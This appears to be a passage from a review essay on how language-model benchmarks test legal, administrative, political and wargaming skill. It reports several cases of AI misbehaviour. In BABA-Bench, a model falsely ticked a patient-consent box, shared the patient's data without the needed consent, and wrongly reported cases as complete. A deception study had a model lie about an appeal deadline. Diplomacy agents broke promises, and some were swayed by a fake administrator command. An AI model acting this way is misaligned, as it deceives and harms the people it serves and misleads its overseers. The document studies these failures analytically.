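| Karp and colleagues | Judge, in writing | Nobody | Official examiners, then GPT-4o |
| Jia and colleagues (trials) | Judge | Nobody; the parties argue with each other | Fixed rules and GPT-4o |
| Zuo and colleagues | Lawyer | Qwen3.5-Plus | Fixed rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Supreme Court justice | Nobody; the advocate's words are already written | Human readers and language models |
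| Chen and colleagues | Judge | Nobody; the parties argue with each other | Kimi-K2.5 |

Only LegalWorld gives the tested model an opponent. The opponent responds to what the tested model says during a case, but it remembers only that case, so it can't learn the model's habits in one case and exploit them in the next. Qwen3.5-Plus plays the opponent, so it faces a copy of itself when it is the tested model.

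LegalWorld's opponent also has few tactics. The stages come in a fixed order, and the environment leaves out objections to the court's jurisdiction, counterclaims and requests to freeze assets. A real defendant may use some of these mainly to gain time.

Threatening delay can save a litigant money even if the delay would not affect who wins. Suppose a subcontractor sues a contractor for €100,000 with a 60% chance of success, and a trial would cost each side an unrecoverable €20,000. On average, going to trial is worth €40,000 to the subcontractor (60,000 − 20,000) and costs the contractor €80,000 (60,000 + 20,000). Both do better with any settlement between those figures, and if they split the difference they settle at €60,000. The contractor then threatens to drag out the case for a year, which would cost the contractor another €5,000 and the subcontractor, who has to borrow in the meantime,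 another €15,000. The settlement range becomes €25,000 to €85,000 and the midpoint falls to €55,000, so the threat saves the contractor €5,000 before any court hearing.

Both LegalWorld and *Ready Jurist One* include an attempt at mediation during civil trials, but neither scores how good the terms were for the client. Their cases are also poorly suited to measuring this, because they are built from judgments, and a dispute settled early leaves none. Zuo and colleagues also removed appeals that ended before a full hearing, for example by withdrawal. Zhang and colleagues cite Priest and Klein's prediction that cases which reach court have about an even chance of success, since rational parties would settle the others. If so, tests built from judgments contain hard legal questions but few disputes in which a good lawyer mainly helped by keeping the client out of court.

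Judgments are also a poor source for studying disclosure because they describe the evidence that reached the court. A letter that one side held back, or handed over among thousands of irrelevant pages, may leave no trace in them. LegalWorld hides each side's evidence from the other until the court's investigation, but the procedure fixes when the evidence is revealed, whereas a real lawyer often has some choice about what to reveal and when.

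LegalWorld also leaves out the decision to appeal. Its lawyer drafts appeal documents and argues at the second trial, but the environment uses the real case's record to determine which side appeals. A lawyer that wins the simulated first trial could therefore have to draft an appeal because the real client lost. A lawyer who expects an appeal would also argue differently at the first trial, as the depot company had to when it tried to persuade the committee while protecting its written record.

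Some other simulations come closer to these tactics. According to *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, LegalSim is used to find strategies that obey the rules of procedure but cause harm, and AgentMediation simulates the mediation of civil disputes in five stages. In AgentCourt, lawyer models learn by arguing against each other repeatedly, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its developers measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions.

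Liu and colleagues also report that SimCourt, a simulation of Chinese criminal trials, showed potential to outperform human legal practitioners. But SimCourt is scored on how well it predicts the final judgment, and a model could do that very well without being able to win a case against those practitioners. In the five studies in the table, people with legal training marked papers, rated transcripts or compared questions. None of them argued a case against a model, and no model took part in a live dispute.

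## Administration: finding the right procedure and following it

Before the depot company faced its rival at the hearing, it had to get a complete file to the right office. Much administrative work is entirely of this kind and takes only procedural competence. Nobody wants the applicant to fail, but the applicant has to find out who decides, what they need and in what order.

### A patient's case across several organisations

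*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests whether language models can do the work of a patient advocate, who helps a patient obtain care that a clinician has recommended. It contains 47 simulated cases, called worlds, based on real cases that expert advocates had reviewed. A typical world has seven parties, such as insurers, clinics and suppliers, who hold 31 facts between them.

In one world, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The model starts with a short brief and can contact only a few parties. To reach the clinic that can prescribe a new one, it has to get a clue from the patient, use it to find the hospital's operator in a public directory, and ask the operator for the clinic's direct number. It also has to learn from the insurer which supplier to use, request a new prescription, get a letter from the repair firm saying the old walker can't be fixed, arrange delivery,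 and check that the new walker arrived. The patient must consent separately to contact with the clinic, the insurer, the repair firm, and the charity that makes the delivery. A program found one valid route, which takes 27 operations over five simulated days.

The model writes its requests in ordinary language. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matches each request to an item on a hidden menu of things the party can say or do, and a fixed program decides the result. A simulated clerk therefore can't invent a fact or give way out of politeness, as the sycophantic judges in the moot-court study did. Each run allows 150 actions. After every action the model receives an updated file of what it has found, so the test depends more on planning than on memory.

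The same program grades the run. For a strict pass, the model must reach every required outcome, have permission for each protected step, take each fact it uses from a source it has confirmed, and avoid all prohibited actions. The program checks these conditions at each step, so a run with an invalid step fails even if its final result is good. The grade leaves out another 134 rules of conduct that someone would have to check by judging the transcript.

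### The right result by the wrong procedure

Fourteen models attempted each world three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. They reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs but broke a rule in 28% of those, leaving 667 strict passes. In about two thirds of the runs that broke a rule, the model lacked a necessary permission, most often the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and passed strictly in 52.5%.

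One of Opus 5's failures involved a man on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, who wanted a mobility scooter. Opus 5 asked for and got his consent for his primary care office. It then ticked a box on the consent form confirming that he had reviewed how to withdraw his permission, though it had never discussed this with him. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing the consent he had given for the primary care office. In all sixteen runs that reached every outcome in this world, the form contained a false authorisation.

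The models could read a general guide on when to obtain consent, and did so in 76% of runs. On average, they still had a permission failure in 29% of the runs where they read it, compared with 39% of the runs where they didn't. The models chose whether to read the guide, so it may not have caused the difference. The failures were mostly not random, since a model that missed a permission in a world usually missed one again in another run of that world. Opus 5 evidently understood that consent mattered, since it asked for it once, but it didn't see that the wheelchair clinic needed a separate consent.

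Models also stopped too soon. Of the 1,053 runs that missed an outcome, 71% ended because the model closed the case with work still to do. When a model clearly claimed in its final report that the case was complete, it was wrong 32% of the time.

The 95% interval for Opus 5's strict pass rate of 52.5% runs from 42% to 63%, and its results are not significantly better than those of the next five models. All the cases came from one advocacy platform, so the rates may differ for other patients and offices. No human advocate took the test, and a busy one might also book an appointment before sorting out the consent, so it's unclear whether 52.5% is below human performance, or by how much.

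### Giving the model the route

Vasudevan and colleagues then changed one condition at a time for two of the models. In one version, they added to the prompt a complete route that a program had checked. The table gives the strict pass rates.

| Condition | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 29.8% | 44.0% |
| Less reasoning | 10.6% | 17.0% |
| No delays, deadlines or false leads | 22.0% | 32.6% |
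| Route supplied | 91.5% | 97.2% |

When given the route, both models completed nearly every case correctly. Half of the routes have 16 or more steps, and if errors were independent, a model would have to get each step right about 99.4% of the time for 91.5% of its 16-step plans to pass. The models could follow the procedure, so most of their original shortfall came from failing to find it.

Here the models lack applied knowledge of the institution. In the standard test, they had 15 general guides to subjects such as insurance approval and medical equipment. They still had to work out what those rules required for this patient, including which office held the prescription and whose consent was missing. They could not have known the clinic's number in advance, but a good advocate would know whom to ask for it.

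The route contains more than directions, however. It also lists the consents, the evidence and the waiting times, in order. The jump in the pass rate therefore doesn't reveal whether a model had failed to find the right office, overlooked a consent or given up early. Supplying only the list of offices, or only the list of consents, would help to separate these explanations. (Researchers can also compare scores with and without supplied knowledge in tests that have an opponent.)

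The result may not carry over to the strongest models, because they fail differently. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed 99 runs and Muse Spark 1.2 failed 79, and each had reached all the outcomes in only 12 of its failed runs. Opus 5 failed 67 runs but had reached all the outcomes in 41 of them, so it usually failed by breaking a rule along the way. A supplied route would probably help Opus 5 too, but mainly as a checklist.

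A written procedure isn't always enough, either. SOP-Bench gives agents operating procedures that experts wrote for fields such as logistics and finance, and the tools to follow them. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports success rates on SOP-Bench of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Both models are older than the leading ones in BABA-Bench. Their task was also harder, because a general procedure covers many cases and the agent must work out which parts apply. An agent following the verified route doesn't have to do this.

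The form of the instructions also matters. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a different benchmark with nearly the same name, SOPBench. On its banking tasks, the score was 70.4 with the official prose and 86.4 when the researchers rewrote the rules as pseudo-code, a structured outline that resembles a computer program. The score rose to 92.8 when software also showed the model only the part of the procedure it was working on. That software helped two strong models but harmed weak ones. A test that supplies the procedure has to specify its form, since a model may fail with a page of prose and succeed with a checklist.

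### When the applicant is unclear

Sometimes the difficulty lies with the person who needs help. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had seven models match simulated users with social services in Indiana. GPT-4.1-mini played the users in 240 conversations, and the database held 3,971 services from the state's public directory. The model being tested asked about the user's needs, searched the database by criteria such as place, time and eligibility, and then recommended a service.

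Li and colleagues scored the search and the recommendation separately. Qwen3.7-Max recommended exactly the right service or services in 67.5% of conversations, the highest share. GPT-5.4 was best at the search, but its search criteria fully matched the user's requirements in only 38.8% of conversations. Models therefore often recommended the right service despite an incomplete or incorrect search. A missing criterion could send someone to an office that is closed whenever they are free. The search score is strict, though, because one wrong field counts as a complete failure.

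In half of the conversations, what the user first asks for doesn't exist. For example, a user might want a food pantry that is open on Friday mornings in their own county when there is none. The user would accept an alternative but mentions it only if the model asks. GPT-5.4 found the right service in 55.8% of these conversations, compared with 72.5% of the others. Qwen3.6-35B found it in 38.3%, compared with 85.0%. Both models often failed even though the prompt told them to ask, after an empty search, whether the place, time or method of contact could change. The near-perfect execution in BABA-Bench therefore doesn't hold for every model and procedure.

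Models had the most trouble with users who contradicted themselves, for example by saying "Thursday morning works for me, but I cannot do Thursday morning." These users give the true answer if the model asks for clarification. GPT-5.4 found the right service for 81.3% of clear, cooperative users but only 18.8% of contradictory ones, and every model got the search fully right in fewer than 15% of conversations with contradictory users. The limit of eight turns may explain part of this. Six of the seven models averaged more than seven turns with these users, which left little room for another question. The seventh, Qwen3.6-35B, averaged about four turns and found the right service most often, in half of the cases.

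Users who asked for something the model could not do, such as paying their electricity bill, had a much smaller effect. Models found the right service for 48% to 73% of these users.

### Reading the records without acting on them

Both of these tests make clear what the person wants done. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) examines what models do when the instruction is vague. Its four folders of fictional records cover a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a waterway monitoring programme. Each folder contains problems that the team would have to settle, such as a pending review or a gap in the data. Ten models, many of them small or old by present standards, could read and write files for up to 50 turns.

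| Instruction | Read the records | Produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, such as "Do what you want." | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
| Write a short summary of the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The first row is weak evidence of a fault, because leaving a hospital's records alone may be sensible when an agent is told to do what it wants. Under the second instruction, which is closer to what a manager might write, the nine models named at least one of the problems in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. Similarly, the car negotiators noted what the other side wanted but didn't use it.

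However, the models had no way to ask anyone a question. In 32% of these runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction. A new employee would ask a colleague for one, but Kozachek and Srivastava had to count the model's response as inaction.

The tenth model given the second instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs. In 35%, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. No other model did this under that instruction. For a public office, a report with a wrong budget figure may be worse than no report. The researchers' university used the test to choose an admissions assistant. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because none of its files contradicted the records or was empty boilerplate.

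### Friction and opposition

The obstacles in these tests are friction, meaning that they come from how an office works or how a person talks and don't depend on what the applicant is trying to achieve. They are not opposition, in which someone who wants the applicant to fail chooses each new obstacle in response to what the applicant does.

Persistence usually overcomes friction. If a clerk answers one call in three at random, an applicant who calls five times has an 87% chance of getting through (1 − (2/3)⁵). But if the clerk recognises the number and doesn't want to talk, the fifth call is no more likely to succeed than the first, and the office may realise from the calls that an appeal is coming.

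BABA-Bench includes plenty of friction, such as a surgeon's office that answers only on the third attempt and suppliers that turn out to be false leads. The two models in the table above scored lower without it, perhaps because some delays had given them useful information about the case. Coping with these delays is not evidence that a model could cope with resistance.

The worlds also exclude opposition by design. Vasudevan and colleagues keep a world only if a program can find a safe route through it. Completing one safe step never closes off another safe route, whereas an opponent would try to close routes. The contradictory users in HoosierHelp want help and clear up the confusion when asked, and in *Read and Ignore* nobody replies. So none of these results shows how an agent would fare against an official who resists.

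Friction can be deliberate. An insurer might keep its appeals process confusing because confused patients give up. As long as the process stays the same whatever the patient does, an advocate can learn it once and use it again. The friction becomes opposition when the insurer's staff adapt to what each patient does.

In one example from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 plays an insurer's agent. The insurer has told a customer that its denials are final. The customer doubts this and asks whether an appeal is possible. The model admits that the plan has an appeals process but falsely claims that the time limit for this denial has passed. The model in the walker case has to rely on the insurer for the coverage rules. An advocate who relied on this insurer in the same way would drop a valid appeal.

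*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing an agent in such a situation. A model plays a hospital's billing agent, which chats warmly with the patient's agent and asks how much the patient has in savings as if the question were routine. The benchmark checks whether the patient's agent reveals private information or makes false claims about the patient. But the billing agent's prompt specifies the question, so a patient's agent that deflects it may still fail against a billing agent that is free to try other tactics.

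## Politics and diplomacy: coalitions, alliances and crises

Passing a bill takes more than knowing how many votes it needs. Members of a council or parliament, unlike a clerk who checks forms, have requests of their own and may withdraw their support when someone makes a better offer.

Suppose three parties of equal size sit on a town council, and a bill needs the votes of two. Party A wants a bridge and Party B wants a school. The table shows what each project is worth to each party.

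| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| School | −2 | +5 | −2 |

Each bill fails on its own because two parties would lose from it. If A and B vote for each other's bills, both pass, and A and B each gain 3 while C loses 4. C can then offer to vote for the bridge if A votes against the school. This would raise A's gain to 5 and cut C's loss to 2. If the bridge comes up first, A doesn't need C's offer, since it can accept B's vote for the bridge and then vote against the school. B can protect itself by insisting that the council vote on both projects in a single bill.

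Breaking the agreement gives A 2 extra points once. If A and B would otherwise make a similar trade next year, worth 3 to A, then A loses more than it gains by breaking the agreement, unless C would make an equally good partner. Political skill therefore includes abilities that a written test on the voting rule would not cover: counting the majorities that could form, finding trades that others will accept, and judging when an ally is about to leave or when to leave first.

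### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy consists largely of such decisions. Seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player starts with three or four centres and can maintain one army or fleet for each centre held. In every spring and autumn turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private, and then submit orders that take effect at the same time. Players are free to break the promises they make. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. A single unit can't push out a single defender, so most attacks need support, often from an ally. A player who controls 18 centres wins, and otherwise the survivors may agree to a draw.

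In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a system that played the full game of Diplomacy, including the messages between players, at a human level. Meta reported that in 40 anonymous online games Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. A planning module predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's. A separate language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on records of human games, wrote messages to fit the plan.

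This division of labour let Wongkamjan and colleagues ask which part won the games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), they found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, not better communication. Cicero's record is therefore good evidence that a system containing a language model can beat people at Diplomacy, but weak evidence that the language model could persuade them.

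### General models at the board

Cicero needed special training, but Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets general models play Diplomacy without any. It describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and gives each model a private diary and a record of its relations with the other powers. In the main comparison, the tested model always played France, in 20 games that ended by the game year 1925, with three rounds of messages per turn. Six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model that Mistral built for programming, played the other powers.

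The score adds the number of years a player survives to the number of centres it holds at the end, with a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Google's small Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. If the years count from 1900, as these numbers suggest, a player gets 25 points just for surviving to 1925. Assuming no bonus, o3's score would then mean about 16 centres and Gemma's about four, one more than France has at the start. The margins of error of the top six models overlap.

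These scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. One exception to the trend was Qwen3-235B, which was rated 67 points above Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena but scored 35.4 in Diplomacy, against Maverick's 39.0.

Duffy and colleagues also ran games without messages to see how negotiation affected play. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in these games, compared with 0.65 points in the games with messages. They suggest that o3's lead was smaller with messages because its good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. This would be a political weakness, but a rough calculation from the reported p-values indicates that the difference between the two leads could easily be due to chance.

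A bigger problem is that the opponents are weak. Small models often ordered their units to hold when they could have advanced. Mistral-Small did so with 59% of its orders under basic instructions. When Duffy and colleagues told it in the strongest terms that holding loses and moving wins, the share fell to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the basic instructions and 9 of 10 with the aggressive ones. A high score as France may therefore reflect willingness to attack passive neighbours more than skill with allies.

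Small models were also gullible in ways that people are not. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of talks to win over the other powers, which were all played by Mistral-Small and all regarded Turkey as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness, but a message disguised as an administrator's command changed the other powers' attitudes more than twice as much as any of these tactics. A human ambassador would ignore such a command, so we can learn little about political persuasion from this result.

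### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also checked whether four models kept their promises, in eight games each. One instance of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and another compared them with France's next orders. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 25% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
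| Not to attack | 34% | 19% | 49% | 29% |
| To join an attack | 62% | 60% | 62% | 78% |
| To support a unit | 74% | 66% | 72% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as an emerging sense of strategic cost, since the models kept promises that left them free and broke those that tied up their units. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A player keeps a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires a correct order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The count includes failures to act as broken promises, so some of the "betrayals" were probably mistakes. The labels are uncertain too. When GPT-4o judged the same messages several times at different settings, its verdicts agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

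These rates don't show whether breaking a promise paid off. On the town council, A should leave B when the gain exceeds the value of later trades, so a party that never left would sometimes do worse. Kimi-K2 appears to have adjusted to its opponents, since it wrote aggressive messages to weak players and became much more restrained with stronger ones.

### Writing like a successful player

Even if messages mattered less than moves in Cicero's games, better messages might still help a player whose moves are no better than anyone else's. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to label eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 online games between people. The tactics included discussing moves, sharing information about a third player, building rapport, apologising and reassuring.

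Players who used any of these tactics in a given year tended to gain more centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres. This is weak evidence that the tactics cause success, because a player whose plans are working has more moves to discuss and more people who want to discuss them.

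Li and colleagues then picked 1,000 negotiations from these games and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write one side's next reply. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning differed most from people, particularly in discussing moves and sharing information. Training on 18,420 human messages from turns that had gone well for the player brought all three models closer to the human style.

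Li and colleagues did not test whether the trained models would win more games. The human style they used for comparison came from both losing and winning players, so a model could be close to it without negotiating well.

### Simulated coalitions and the record of real ones

Several groups have simulated the talks that form real governments and laws, which involve manifestos and budgets that the game Diplomacy lacks. POLCA (2024) has language models negotiate on behalf of parties and compares the results with the coalitions that actually formed. PoliCon (2026) gives models 2,225 records from the European Parliament and asks them to draft texts that could win agreement. Another language model scores the drafts. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) report that PoliCon's models leaned towards the positions of the dominant parties. They criticise POLCA for judging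 only the final outcome, which doesn't show who obtained what.

Their own simulation covers the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They trained a separate version of Gemma 3 on the manifesto of each of the three parties that formed the government: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. Each model received the relevant passages of its party's manifesto before each statement. The N-VA model also acted as the *formateur*, the politician who leads the talks. It drafted an agreement on each of 22 topics, over four rounds per topic.

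The formateur's instructions included each party's Banzhaf index, a measure of how often a party's votes turn a losing combination into a winning one. The three parties had 35, 19 and 16 of the parliament's 124 seats. Together they had 70, and a majority required 63, so the government would lose its majority if any one of them left. By this count, the smallest party was as necessary as the largest, although a partner has less leverage if the others can replace it.

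Van Mulders and colleagues traced the provisions of the simulated agreements back to the parties' manifestos and gave each party more credit for provisions that survived intact. N-VA received 40% of the credit, CD&V 32% and Open Vld 28%. These figures lie between an equal split and the parties' shares of the coalition's seats (50%, 27% and 23%), so the result looks like a plausible bargain. But N-VA may also lead because its model wrote the drafts. The simulation fixed the three partners in advance, so no party could seek a better offer elsewhere, as C tempts A to do on the town council.

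Van Mulders and colleagues then compared the simulated provisions with the agreement the parties adopted in 2019. About 10% matched it fully and another 36% partly. The researchers regard this as notable fidelity to the real outcome, but factors other than skilful negotiation could explain it. They took the 22 topics from the real agreement. The real negotiators also worked from the manifestos, so a program that copied manifesto promises without bargaining would match some provisions too. Gemma 3 came out in 2025, and its training data may include the 2019 agreement or news coverage of it.

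The size of this last effect is hard to estimate. About a quarter of the provisions with no source in the manifestos or opening statements still matched the real agreement at least partly. Either recall or general knowledge of what Belgian governments do could explain these matches. But the unmatched provisions mostly contained invented budgets, deadlines and institutions, such as a target of 1.15% of national income for education, and a model that remembered the agreement in detail would have made fewer such errors. Researchers could test for recall by altering the manifestos and checking whether the model's agreement changes accordingly, but Van Mulders and colleagues leave this to future work.

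Recall is also a problem when models forecast what a legislature will do. For *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents on AI, and had models predict whether a measure would pass, whom it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. A model given only the bill reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on passage. A rule based only on the jurisdiction reached 0.86, because some places pass far more of the measures in the collection than others. Giving the model earlier events as well raised its score to 0.89. A system of several agents reached 0.96, but Le, Bui and colleagues mark that result as contaminated.

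They also explain that a clean test is hard to build because only recent bills are sure to be absent from a model's training data, and a bill counts as failed only when its legislature adjourns, which can take two years. They found three failed measures recent enough to use. They have recorded predictions for 68 other measures and will score them after the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

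Le and colleagues also had agents for governments and companies propose joint action to one another. None of the 77 coalitions that formed crossed the divide between the United States and China. When the agents were instructed to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did. The agents could evidently make such deals, but whether they did depended on the prompt.

### Readiness to escalate and skill in a crisis

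The distinction between willingness and ability matters more when the choice is whether to open fire. Suppose a government wants to keep a strait open to its ships and avoid war, and its options have the following chances.

| Option | Strait stays open | War |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 40% | 5% |
| Fire warning shots | 60% | 15% |
| Fire at the other side's vessels | 55% | 50% |

Compared with holding fire, warning shots raise the chance of keeping the strait open by 20 percentage points and the chance of war by 10. A government should therefore fire them only if it considers war less than twice as bad as losing the strait. Two equally skilled advisers could disagree because they have different preferences. Firing at the vessels is less likely than warning shots to keep the strait open and more likely to start a war, so an adviser who shares the government's aims and recommends it has made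 a mistake.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Each team advised the US President on a stand-off with Chinese vessels, then on how to respond after a new AI-controlled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The experts and models played separately. No opponent reacted to their choices, because the researchers assigned China's behaviour at random and the first decision did not affect the second.

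Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action, so it can reveal differences in preference but not in skill. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. If similarity to experts measured skill, GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three models, would be the best strategist. In the stand-off, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two models to fire at the Chinese vessels.

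Including the President's orders in the briefing unexpectedly made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. The orders were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The model may have given most weight to protecting service members, which came first, or it may have misjudged what firing would lead to. Its chosen actions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the game attaches no probabilities to them.

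One result looks more like a lack of ability. The models wrote discussions among members of a simulated team, and the models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. The members also rarely disagreed. A model with this weakness would be poor at predicting how a real opponent of either kind would act.

Before concluding that a model prefers escalation, we also need to know that its choices are fairly stable. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used nearly the same game but let five models answer in their own words. They asked each model the same question 20 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five gave substantially different advice from one run to the next. For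 most models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than chance did. Some unpredictability is useful against an opponent, as in the depot game, but the wording of the briefing shouldn't change how often a player makes each choice.

*WGSR-Bench* has reference answers, so it comes closer to measuring skill. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) based its roughly 1,200 questions on recorded battles from a Chinese wargaming platform and also tested about 150 people on them. One part is about opponents. In some questions, the player sees what an opponent did and has to infer its attitude to risk and whether it seeks quick or long-term gains. In others, the player is told these traits and has to predict the opponent's next action. People without special training scored 77.9 overall, and DeepSeek-R1, the best of three models, scored 49.1. R1 scored lowest, 21.9,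 when predicting the actions of a cautious opponent, even though the question described the opponent as cautious. Models made a similar error in the theory-of-mind tests.

In another part, people and models answered questions about what to do and wrote plans, which a language model marked. The strongest human players scored 92.3, experienced players 80.7, GPT-4.1 60.0 and ordinary participants 45.0. The ordinary participants beat the models at reading opponents but lost to the best model at writing plans, although Yin and colleagues tested different models in the two parts. The marking may have favoured the models, because it rewards clarity and completeness, and a fluent plan can score well on both without being tested against an opponent.

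## Fictional institutions and changed rules

A model that simulates real coalition talks may recall their outcome from its training data, but it can't do so for talks in a country that a researcher has just invented. Several groups have therefore tested models on new rules that the prompt states in full, so that a model can't succeed by recalling the rules or fail because it has never seen them.

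Testers can change one or more rules of a real institution or game, creating a counterfactual-rule variant, or they can write the rules of a fictional institution and give them to the model in full. Memory may still help in both cases, since a model may recognise a familiar game under a new description or reuse a tactic that worked in a similar one.

### How much to change

Take an assembly of nine members in which a bill needs five yes votes. A tester could change it a little or a lot.

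| Change | Example | What a fall in score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| New names, same rules | Members become "wardens" and bills become "tallies" | The model relied on familiar words |
| One new rule | Abstentions count as yes | The model kept playing by the usual rule |
| Several new rules that interact | Absent members also count as abstaining | The model didn't work out what the rules do together |
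| Everything invented | Villages bid for river water with promises of labour | The model relied on the plan of a familiar institution |

Suppose a legislature has two new rules, one counting absence as abstention and the other counting abstentions as yes votes. Four members support a bill, five oppose it, and one of the opponents is away on the day of the vote. With only one of the rules, the bill gets four yes votes and fails, but with both it gets five and passes. A player who sees this will try to hold the vote while an opponent is away, although neither rule mentions timing.

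To test whether a model copes with two new rules at once, a tester also needs its score under each rule alone. Suppose it wins 90% of games in the original assembly, 85% with one new rule and 80% with the other. If the losses added up, it would win 75% with both. If it wins only 60%, the interaction between the rules accounts for the remaining 15 points of the loss.

A model can rely least on memory when the institution is wholly invented, but then there is no original version to compare its score with, so a low score may only mean that the game is hard.

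### Familiar games in disguise

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) changes the description of tic-tac-toe without changing the game. In one version, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The nine numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so each winning set of numbers matches a winning line. A player who holds 2 and 5 threatens to win by taking 8, just as a player with two marks on a diagonal threatens to win by taking the third square.

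A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. Another uses a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. Nine models played 100 games of each version against a program that plays perfectly. The table shows how often they chose a best move, excluding positions where every move was equally good. It also shows how often summaries of their reasoning named tic-tac-toe.

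| Model | Best moves, standard game | Best moves, sum to 30 | Best moves, river story | Named the game, sum to 30 | Named the game, river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 42.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% | 53.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 58.1% | 85.9% |
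| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 41.4% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 63.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 43.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 27.7% | 76.4% |

Most scores changed little. Rada and Lisý conclude that the remaining mistakes come from how models reason about a position, not from faulty memories of tic-tac-toe. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results in the sum-to-30 game fit this conclusion well. It named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of cases but almost always found a best move.

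The river story fits it less well, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 each lost more than 20 points. Models that named the game more often in this version also tended to play it better, with a correlation of 0.87 across the nine models, compared with 0.10 in the sum-to-30 game. Recognition may have let models use what they already knew about tic-tac-toe, or the stronger models may be better at both recognising the game and playing it. The naming rates are a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognise a game without saying so.

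Disguising Nim, a game about removing stones from piles, also had little effect on most scores. But a disguise can reveal reliance on memory only if the model plays the original game well. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games of Connect Four to a search program that sometimes makes mistakes, lasting only about ten moves on average. They played so poorly that disguising Connect Four would have told Rada and Lisý very little about them.

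### Rules supplied at the start

In General Game Playing competitions, programs receive the rules of a game, written as logical statements, only when play begins. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave four models the rules of 35 such games. The models had to work out the position after one or more moves, or list the legal moves, but they did not have to try to win. An exact program checked the answers.

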